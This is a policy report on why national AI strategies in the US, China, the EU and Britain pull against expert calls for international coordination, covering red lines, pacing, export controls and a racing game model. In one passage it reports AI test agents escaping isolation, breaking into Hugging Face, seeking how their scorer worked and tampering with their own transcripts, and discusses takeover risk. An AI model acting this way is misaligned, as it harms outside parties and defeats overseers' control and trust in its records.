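# Why national AI policies pull against expert advice on coordination, and what organisations can do about it

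## What do experts ask governments to do together?

Many of the scientists who build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) want governments to manage its dangers together, under common rules, with each country able to check that the others comply. But national policies mostly reward getting ahead of rivals. At the United Nations in September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and the next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, as Aguirre (2026) recounts in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

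Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work, followed by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. Few others can build frontier models, because doing so takes enormous computing power, specialised chips, data and skilled researchers. Many governments therefore depend on the companies for access to the systems and for information about the systems' capabilities, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard notes.

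The dangers reach well beyond the countries where these companies are based, but laws mostly apply only within a country's borders. A criminal in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a hospital in a third. If AI helps someone design a virus, the virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to make a vaccine, ship it and give it to one recipient at a time.

Experts usually describe this difficulty as a collective action problem, in which each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that slows down to make its models safer. The company immediately loses ground to its competitors, while the benefit goes to society at large. Companies are therefore tempted to race, meaning to develop AI faster and less safely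 than they would without rivals. Axios reported the same reasoning within the industry in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Leading developers thought a slowdown might become necessary, but none thought it could risk slowing down alone.

### Self-improving AI and the break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the calls made in 2026 concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, compared it to a family tree. Someone asks a current AI to create a better one, its child, then asks the child to do the same, and so on. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good called the possible result an "intelligence explosion".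 Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that self-improvement might bring important gains without leading to explosive growth.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for taking this possibility seriously. Its 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The authors from companies signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek news site InfoCom in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so their signatures do not commit their employers.

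They argue that once AI systems can do expert-level research at running costs like today's, a single company's computing power could sustain the equivalent of millions of researchers, compared with the few thousand at most that a frontier company employs now. These AI researchers would build better systems, which would enlarge and improve the research workforce again. Anthropic has reported that the share of its own research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

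Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on what economists call the returns to research effort, *r*, which accounts for both the growth in research labour and the increasing difficulty of discoveries as the easy ones run out. Progress fades when *r* is below 1, keeps a steady pace at exactly 1, and accelerates above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks.

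The need for computing power may well be another obstacle, because researchers use it to run the experiments that test their ideas. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether they have to. The authors call their evidence preliminary and mixed, and they base their case on how much is at stake.

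The worry about control has a more concrete basis. In July 2026 OpenAI gave a series of hacking tests to about 1,200 AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but Chan and colleagues report that they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, in search of private information. They then tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that investigated the case, found that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Its main purpose seemed to be to find out how the program that scored the tests worked.

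The incident changed the tone of the debate, and that summer company leaders, UN officials and campaigners all cited it. Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, discussed it in his Hinton Lectures in November. He argued that the agents followed almost the same path as an attempted AI takeover would, except that they did not come to treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over entirely. These exceptions are large, so the break-in is much firmer evidence that containment can fail than that AI systems will seek power.

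### From reporting incidents to prohibiting superintelligence

Experts' requests to governments range from exchanging information to giving up a technology altogether. The further a request goes, the more a government stands to lose if others agree to it and then cheat.

**Report incidents.** A government would tell others when an AI system has caused serious harm or escaped its operator's control, so that they can check their own systems for the same fault. Chan and colleagues list this among the confidence-building measures that could lower the risk of conflict between rival states, along with common norms for reporting early-warning signs. But governments can only report incidents they know about. Developers use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and a company could automate much of its research without any outsider noticing. Chan and colleagues therefore want policymakers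 to consider requiring developers to send standardised reports to governments and independent auditors. These would cover the share of research that AI does, the pace of progress, the use of AI in high-stakes research decisions, and incidents involving internal systems.

Experts ask governments to **share test methods**, so that one country can judge another's models by a measure both accept. On 23 November 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by asking member states to develop a multilateral framework within a year, with common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face had made a similar request to the UN Security Council, for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.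 Guterres has no power to impose any of this, and Business Standard notes that countries would still have to agree on the standards and how to apply them.

**Set common red lines.** A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states forbid under all circumstances. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the think tank The Future Society launched at the UN in September 2025, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The signatories come from both sides of the main geopolitical divide. They include Hinton, Bengio and Pachocki, as well as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

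The organisers envisage a treaty, national regulators that license advanced systems, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that verifies compliance. They see red lines as the minimum that even rivals can agree on. Their examples include bans on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and on systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, had already called for international cooperation to enforce such limits.

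However, the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This makes it easier to sign but postpones the hard work of defining the lines. Under the example on self-improvement, a company whose managers approve every training run could claim to comply, no matter how much of the research its AI does. The timetable has also slipped. Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions when he spoke in Barbados, five weeks before the campaign's deadline.

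**Pace development.** In the AI industry, "pacing" means deliberately limiting the speed of development. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signers at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026). In a copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. Willison later put the total at 1,324. The signers include Amodei, Clark, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company.

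The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they want to prepare for later coordination and are not asking anyone to change speed now. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and The Decoder reported that the signers disagree among themselves. The signatures do not bind their employers, but they show that many people inside the companies consider a lone slowdown unrealistic and look to governments for the means to slow down together.

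Chan and colleagues suggest that those means might include limits on how much capabilities may rise within a given period, the option to pause particular research in data centres, and tools to verify that parties keep to an agreement. Christiano goes further than either group. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop later when it matters most. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and no human can stop them. He admits that no quantitative model supports the figure and that any number is one person's opinion. He looks to transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination as remedies.

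A narrower proposal would limit one kind of research, recursive self-improvement (RSI), until developers can do it safely. CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, an organisation that convenes governments and experts, called on states to do this on 24 September 2026. By 28 September, twenty-two organisations and nine individuals had signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). The signatories object that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits. They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold and immediately open negotiations on an authority that can verify it. Their other demands overlap with the milder requests: swift public reports of serious incidents, independent auditors who choose what to test and may publish what they find, and arrangements for shutting systems down in an emergency.

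**Prohibit superintelligence.** In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the think tank that Anthony Aguirre heads, published a letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, from both American political parties, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. By September 2026 Aguirre was asking every country to halt work on recursive self-improvement and to bar any company that could not meet basic safety requirements from its market. Bengio also wants a ban on fully autonomous self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*.

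In the US Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act the same month. It would also pause advanced development while the federal government writes safety rules. A national ban of this kind would not solve the collective action problem, which is why Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, calls for both an immediate stop to the training of new frontier models and a deal with China to make the stop international.

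### How far the experts agree

Experts agreed that the danger deserved governments' attention before there was any agreement about the remedy. In 2023 Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Hinton signed a single sentence, reported by TIME, that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy. The later calls do, but their supporters overlap, so adding up the signatures would exaggerate the consensus. Pachocki, for example, signed the red lines call and the pacing letter and co-wrote the September paper. Bengio co-wrote the same paper, which lists fairly moderate options, in the same month that he asked for a ban. Some signers evidently support a modest step because it is attainable, while hoping for a larger one.

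Saeri and colleagues provide a better measure. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and from universities, companies, governments and civil society; 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant at least a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

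The experts rated racing among the most severe risks, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers call racing "competitive dynamics" and define it as competition among developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030 (confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6%) if governments and organisations carried on as before. If they took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the figure fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. With the same measures, the chances for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power all stayed above 10%.

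Saeri and colleagues' results support the view that experts fear racing and expect action to help. The researchers did not ask which measures would work, so the results leave open whether the right action is a common test or a treaty. They are also careful not to conclude that experts consider racing unusually treatable, because a risk that starts high has more room to fall, and because they described the measures so briefly that each participant may have imagined a different set of policies. The experts answered more clearly on responsibility, which for most risks they put mainly on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. But when participants named their three greatest concerns, no more than 26.8% of them chose any single risk.

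Participants from Europe and North America made up 79% of the sample, so the study is a poor guide to opinion in China. Some experts volunteered, and worried people may be more likely to do so. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. Forecasters in tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but their threshold was 800 million deaths instead of one million, which accounts for an unknown part of the difference. The 16.6% also covers outcomes as different as a loss of 100 billion dollars and extinction.

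Some experts reject the premise. Common Dreams reports that Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a cosmologist at the University of New Hampshire, told readers on social media that there is no risk of superintelligence arriving, and that the real threat comes from people who would use the technology for authoritarian rule. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is absent from the September paper. That same month, the French magazine Alliancy reported him calling large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. In the Harvard Gazette, Zittrain describes the reasoning behind this kind of doubt without adopting it: systems that match patterns in earlier work may be badly suited to the conceptual leaps that real improvement needs. He thinks anyone with a firm timetable is deluded or selling something, but notes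 that some of the boldest suppositions of 10 or 15 years ago have come true. Even if LeCun is right about the long run, his objection does not apply to the Hugging Face incident, because the agents involved were present-day systems.

Critics also question how governments could enforce Bengio's ban, since they would have to monitor training systems and computing facilities around the world. Chan and colleagues favour stronger powers but warn that a government could misuse them to slow every company except a favourite, and that delay would postpone medical and scientific benefits. American politicians most often hear the objection that the United States must not let China develop superintelligence first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up in San Francisco and wants a temporary global pause, answers that China worries about the same danger and that it is far too early to give up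 on an international policy.

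## How do national AI policies pull the other way?

The fear that China will build superintelligence first is well established in American policy. In July 2025 the Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, whose introduction calls "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance in the technology a national security imperative. No other major power states its aim so bluntly, but China, the European Union and Britain also favour faster development or delay rules that might slow it. All four follow some of the experts' advice, mostly at home and on their own terms.

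### The United States: build fast and sell widely

The 2025 US AI Action Plan has three parts, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University: speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in diplomacy and security. Much of the first part is about removing rules. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), agencies should find and repeal federal regulations that needlessly hinder AI. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, should review every investigation it opened under President Biden to check whether its theories of liability burden innovation. Agencies that fund AI projects should consider how each state regulates AI, and give less where a state's rules might make the money less effective. The administration promises not to interfere with "prudent laws", but does not define the term.

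The administration wants to sell the "full stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join what it calls America's AI alliance. It reasons that if American companies don't meet the demand, these countries will buy from rivals and come to depend on them. Companies therefore gain by building quickly and selling widely, and the plan offers them no reward for going slower.

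Other recommendations resemble those of safety researchers. The administration admits that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It wants a research programme on controlling AI systems and on interpretability (understanding a model's inner workings). It also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, to work with developers to find out whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Laboratories with federal funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The administration even considers it essential that other countries adopt these safeguards.

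On incidents, however, the plan focuses on domestic warnings. A centre would share warnings about AI security among operators of American infrastructure, and federal agencies would tell companies about known weaknesses. The experts want governments to warn one another as well. The administration also wants CAISI to use its tests to compare American systems with those of adversaries and to report on the state of international competition. The same measurements could support a common safety standard, but only if the government shared them.

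The Trump administration rejects international oversight of AI. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also rejected global governance of AI in general. AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he repeated this rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Trump took the same position at the UN in September 2026.

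Kratsios argued that sweeping regulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and increases the danger that someone will use AI for tyranny and conquest, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Chan and colleagues share part of this worry about strong government powers. But Kratsios also dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, connects this scepticism with the administration's stance on global rules. A government that doubts the danger has little reason to accept limits meant to prevent it. Axios (2025) pointed out that if an AI disaster happens, the United States may not be part of any global agreement on dealing with it.

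He also praised the "cooperation of statesmen", which left some room for diplomacy. The administration apparently objects more to international bodies with authority over the United States than to deals between governments. Russia also resisted the forum. Its delegate warned that an AI race could threaten humanity's future as an arms race could, then questioned whether the subject belonged in the Security Council at all and complained that Western states had too many seats there.

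### Keeping chips from China

Denial means keeping a rival from the inputs it needs. American officials practise it mainly through export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods abroad. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, has restricted exports of the chips used to train and run frontier models. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier models, for both military and civilian use.

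The policy has loosened at times as well as tightened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with conditions that varied between groups of countries. It also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS warned at the same time that anyone who used Ascend chips, made by the Chinese company Huawei, risked violating American export law.

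In January 2026 the US government relaxed its controls on chip exports to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register show that the government still wanted American customers to come first. A company may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that prohibited users cannot access the chips over the internet.

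By then many Chinese companies had turned to renting time on the best chips in other countries, which was apparently lawful even though buying them was not. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became leading importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. Data centres there supplied computing power to China. A rule from October 2023 had forbidden exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not make clear whether renting counted.

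On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule to close this route, and it took effect three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) states that the agency intends to keep companies in "countries of concern" from training advanced models on American chips. The rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", the administration's official term. Under its main test, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the company itself operates.

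Total processing performance combines the number of operations a chip can perform per second with the length of the numbers it handles. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several sites, because data centres that work as a single system count as one. The rule also applies when an operator changes customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see.

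Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences even when no Chinese customer is involved, although American-owned companies there are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter chip controls. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers from Israel, a close ally, also face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. The rule formally repeals Biden's Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, so it drops a restriction on finished AI systems while tightening those on the hardware that produces them.

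It is unclear how well the rule will survive legal challenges. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that supplying computing power over the internet fell outside its controls, and it had supported a bill that would have given it authority over this. It now maintains that the 2023 rule covered renting all along. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement inside the government, because BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule.

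Export controls slow some AI development, but they differ from pacing because they don't limit how fast American companies can go. A Chinese developer with fewer chips will probably reach dangerous capabilities later, whatever its intentions, and fewer companies at the frontier would be easier to coordinate. But any delay makes AI safer only if somebody uses the extra time to work on safety.

US export controls also give China a reason to build the chips it cannot buy. A Chinese company that loses access to American chips may first rent them abroad. When the US government blocks that too, the company has to manage with less computing power or buy Chinese chips, and its orders then help pay for better ones. It is hard to establish how much of China's progress in chips the controls have caused, because "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015, already aimed to reduce dependence on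 foreign semiconductors, and the controls made that aim more urgent.

China can also practise denial. On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in South Korea. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) links the suspension of the American rule to these talks, in which China agreed to suspend its own restrictions. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the American rule until 9 November 2026.

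The episode shows that mutual denial can produce a truce, at least for a while. It also showed each government its own weak points. The American plan had already called for bringing chip manufacturing home, partly to protect supplies from "disruption by foreign rivals". Chinese planners want self-sufficiency for much the same reason.

### China: shared rules without a slowdown

China asks for far more international governance than the United States does. The Chinese government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. The plan includes ways to test AI for risks, share information about threats and respond to emergencies. These measures are all close to the experts' more modest requests.

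Two months later Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, presented the policy to the Security Council, minutes before Kratsios spoke. He wanted AI to remain under human control and asked all countries, "major countries in particular", to prevent an arms race. He opposed weapons that kill without human intervention, and he wanted the UN to play the central role in governance. Much of this matches the aims of the red lines campaign. But he named no capability that developers should not build and proposed no inspections, so states could endorse his principles without changing their development plans.

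The proposals also serve China's interests. Ma called on countries to reject decoupling, severed supply chains and "artificially imposed technological barriers", a clear reference to American export controls. If countries accepted his principles, they would sell China more chips. He also promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy, and cited a UN resolution, which China had promoted, on helping countries build AI skills. Such efforts win support. At the same meeting, Pakistan's defence minister called the resolution a landmark achievement.

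Washington sees work in international bodies as a contest for influence. The American plan recommends countering Chinese influence in these bodies, including the UN and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards. The administration accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. This suspicion makes it harder for Washington to accept a useful safety proposal from Beijing, and Beijing is presumably just as suspicious of American proposals to spread "American values" through standards.

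China's support for open models also has conflicting effects. Developers of an open model publish its weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. DeepSeek and Z.ai have gained users around the world this way. Open models spread the benefits of AI to countries that cannot afford to train their own, as Chinese diplomats promise. But a developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied, which makes a later pause or safety recall much less effective.

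The United States encourages open models too. The administration's plan calls them essential for rigorous academic research and useful to companies and governments that cannot send sensitive data to an outside supplier. It adds that American open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value". Each country's success with open models makes it harder for the other's government to discourage them.

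When American company leaders called for slower AI development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry rejected a slowdown. This was consistent with Ma's speech a year earlier, which was about how countries should use and control AI, not how fast they should develop it. For a country with fewer advanced chips than its rival, a freeze might also make the gap permanent.

### Europe and Britain: rules under competitive pressure

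The European Union comes closest to turning expert advice into law. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European authorities. A model normally falls into this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The American limit on remote access for Chinese customers is roughly 750 H100 chips, which would need about a year to perform that many operations at 40% of their top speed. The limit is therefore well below what the largest training projects use.

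Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But these powers depend on companies wanting to sell in Europe, so they may not cover the internal use of new systems that worries the experts.

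In the same summer, a set of amendments called the Omnibus postponed other rules in the Act, which cover "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies now have until December 2027 to comply, instead of August 2026, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay matters to people who are treated unfairly because of such software, but it has little to do with superintelligence.

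The amendments are still a good example of regulatory competition, in which a government relaxes a rule, or never introduces it, because others lack it. Usually, a company compares its costs with those of competitors elsewhere and warns that it will lose customers or invest in another country. The government then has to weigh a visible loss of business against a harm that may never occur, and that it can expect little thanks for preventing. If it gives way, companies elsewhere can point to its decision and ask their own governments for the same.

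Competitive pressure explains only part of what happened in Europe. The Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to make European companies more competitive, but it also argued that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late. The Omnibus left the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models unchanged. Competitive pressure weakened parts of the law without dismantling it, which suggests that governments can resist that pressure where they consider a rule important enough.

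The American government puts similar pressure on its own states. A state that regulates AI strictly may lose federal money to one that does not. Companies already see an advantage in weaker rules, and federal officials have deliberately added a reward for states that have them. American export policy also suffers from regulatory competition, because a foreign customer who finds American licences too troublesome may buy from Huawei instead.

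Britain has no frontier AI law to relax. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime and national security. The same week, it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. The lack of a law is weak evidence of regulatory competition, because bills also stall when there isn't enough parliamentary time or agreement.

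The institute continues to test frontier models. David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that the institute had more dedicated researchers than any similar body, and that superintelligence was on the horizon. In response he proposed "resilience", by which he meant learning to use the new tools and building them safely into society. So Britain accepts much of the experts' assessment and pays for research that many of them value, but leaves developers free to decide whether to act on the results.

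### Countries that want AI of their own

"Sovereign AI" usually means that a country can build or run important AI systems with data, computers and models under its own control. South Korea has gone further than most by funding domestic companies to develop large models as alternatives to American and Chinese ones. President Lee Jae-myung, who chaired the Security Council's meeting in 2025, called AI a key source of national power and thought it unrealistic to reverse technological progress. He saw the only viable course as to "compete for national interest while cooperating for the benefit of humankind". South Korea has tried to do both, having also hosted an international summit on AI safety in 2024.

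Poorer countries often start out feeling excluded. Algeria's foreign minister told the same meeting that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Pakistan adopted a national AI policy in July 2025 that includes training for a million people and new infrastructure. Pakistan's defence minister warned that AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly, and predicted that attempts to monopolise the advantage would fail.

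The American government offers these countries a compromise. Kratsios invited allies and trading partners to build their own "sovereign AI ecosystems" with American technology. They would get modern equipment quickly, but Washington could still change the terms. In November 2026, Malaysia and Brazil learned that they would need licences for chips their companies had been able to buy more freely. Restrictions aimed at China therefore give other countries a reason to depend less on American technology.

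Few countries pursuing sovereign AI can currently afford to compete at the frontier, and their projects mostly produce smaller models or local services. These projects do not necessarily make a global agreement harder. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA, and governments would need this kind of information to check almost any limit on training. But each new national developer adds companies and officials who would have to agree to such a limit.

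Leaving aside the direct talks between Washington and Beijing, national policies compare with the experts' requests as follows.

| What experts ask | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Plans to share security warnings at home | Proposes sharing threat information internationally | Requires reports from developers of the largest models | Has no frontier AI law that requires reports |
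| Share test methods | Tests models for national security | Wants common standards, with the UN at the centre | Can evaluate models itself | Tests models and hosts the secretariat of an international safety report |
| Set common red lines | Rejects global governance | Supports human control in principle | Bans some uses within its own market | Has no binding limits on frontier AI |
| Pace development | Speeds up its own and restricts China's chips | Refuses a slowdown | Can restrict unsafe models, but sets no speed limit | Sets no speed limit |
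| Prohibit superintelligence | No ban | No ban | No ban | No ban |

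## Why would a government that accepts the danger still race?

A government can believe the warnings about advanced AI and still decide to build it as fast as possible. Like a company, it falls behind if it slows down alone. Whether racing is the better choice depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with the value of winning, and on what the government expects its rival to do.

### Two states and one prize

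In an example with invented numbers, two states are developing advanced AI, and each can either race or hold back. The winner gets the economic and military advantages of being first, valued at 100, but only if no disaster happens. If one does, each state loses *L*, no matter who caused it.

- If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is 5%.
- If both race, each still has an even chance, but the risk is 30%.
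- If only one races, it wins 90% of the time, and the risk is 20%.

A state's expected payoff is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning and by the chance of avoiding disaster, minus *L* times the chance of disaster. When both states hold back, each gets 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05*L*, which is 47.5 − 0.05*L*. When both race, each gets 35 − 0.3*L*. A state that races alone gets 72 − 0.2*L*, while its rival gets 8 − 0.2*L*.

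| Cost of a disaster (*L*) | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 52 | −12 | 5 |
| 200 | 37.5 | 32 | −32 | −25 |
| 400 | 27.5 | −8 | −72 | −85 |

Suppose first that the prize is worth 100 and a disaster −100. If its rival holds back, a state can expect 52 from racing and 42.5 from restraint. If its rival races, it can expect 5 from racing and −12 from restraint. Racing is better either way, so both states race and each can expect only 5, although each could have expected 42.5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments know that the risk of disaster is 30% when both race, but a government that held back alone would only cut it to 20%, and its chance of winning would fall from one in two to one in ten.

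If a disaster would mean a loss of 200, each state does best by doing what the other does. When its rival holds back, a state gets 37.5 by holding back too and 32 by racing. When its rival races, it gets −25 by racing and −32 by holding back. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too, which here means at least 56% sure. If the loss would be 400, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so the two governments don't need an agreement.

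Against a restrained rival, racing adds 24.5 to a state's expected prize (72 − 47.5) and 15 percentage points to the risk, so racing is the better choice as long as 0.15*L* is less than 24.5, or *L* is below about 163. Against a rival that races, it adds 27 to the expected prize (35 − 8) and 10 points to the risk, so it is the better choice until *L* reaches 270. Between 163 and 270, holding back is better only if the state is confident enough that its rival will hold back too. The confidence needed falls quickly as the danger grows, from 91% when *L* is 170 to 6% when *L* is 260.

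Persuading governments that AI is dangerous can therefore have uneven effects. Their estimate of *L* could triple from 50 to 150 without changing what they do, but a further rise to 180 would make an agreement worth keeping.

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed a related trap, the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, its rival feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. As Dasdan recounts in *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), this can happen even when every state prefers peace, because no higher authority can enforce their promises. American chip controls and China's drive for its own chips follow this pattern. Dasdan treats the security dilemma as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, but states can also fall into it at *L* = 200, where both would rather hold back, and race only because they suspect each other.

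AI gives governments plenty of reasons to suspect each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that governments cannot count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what the systems can do are imprecise. Two governments may look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

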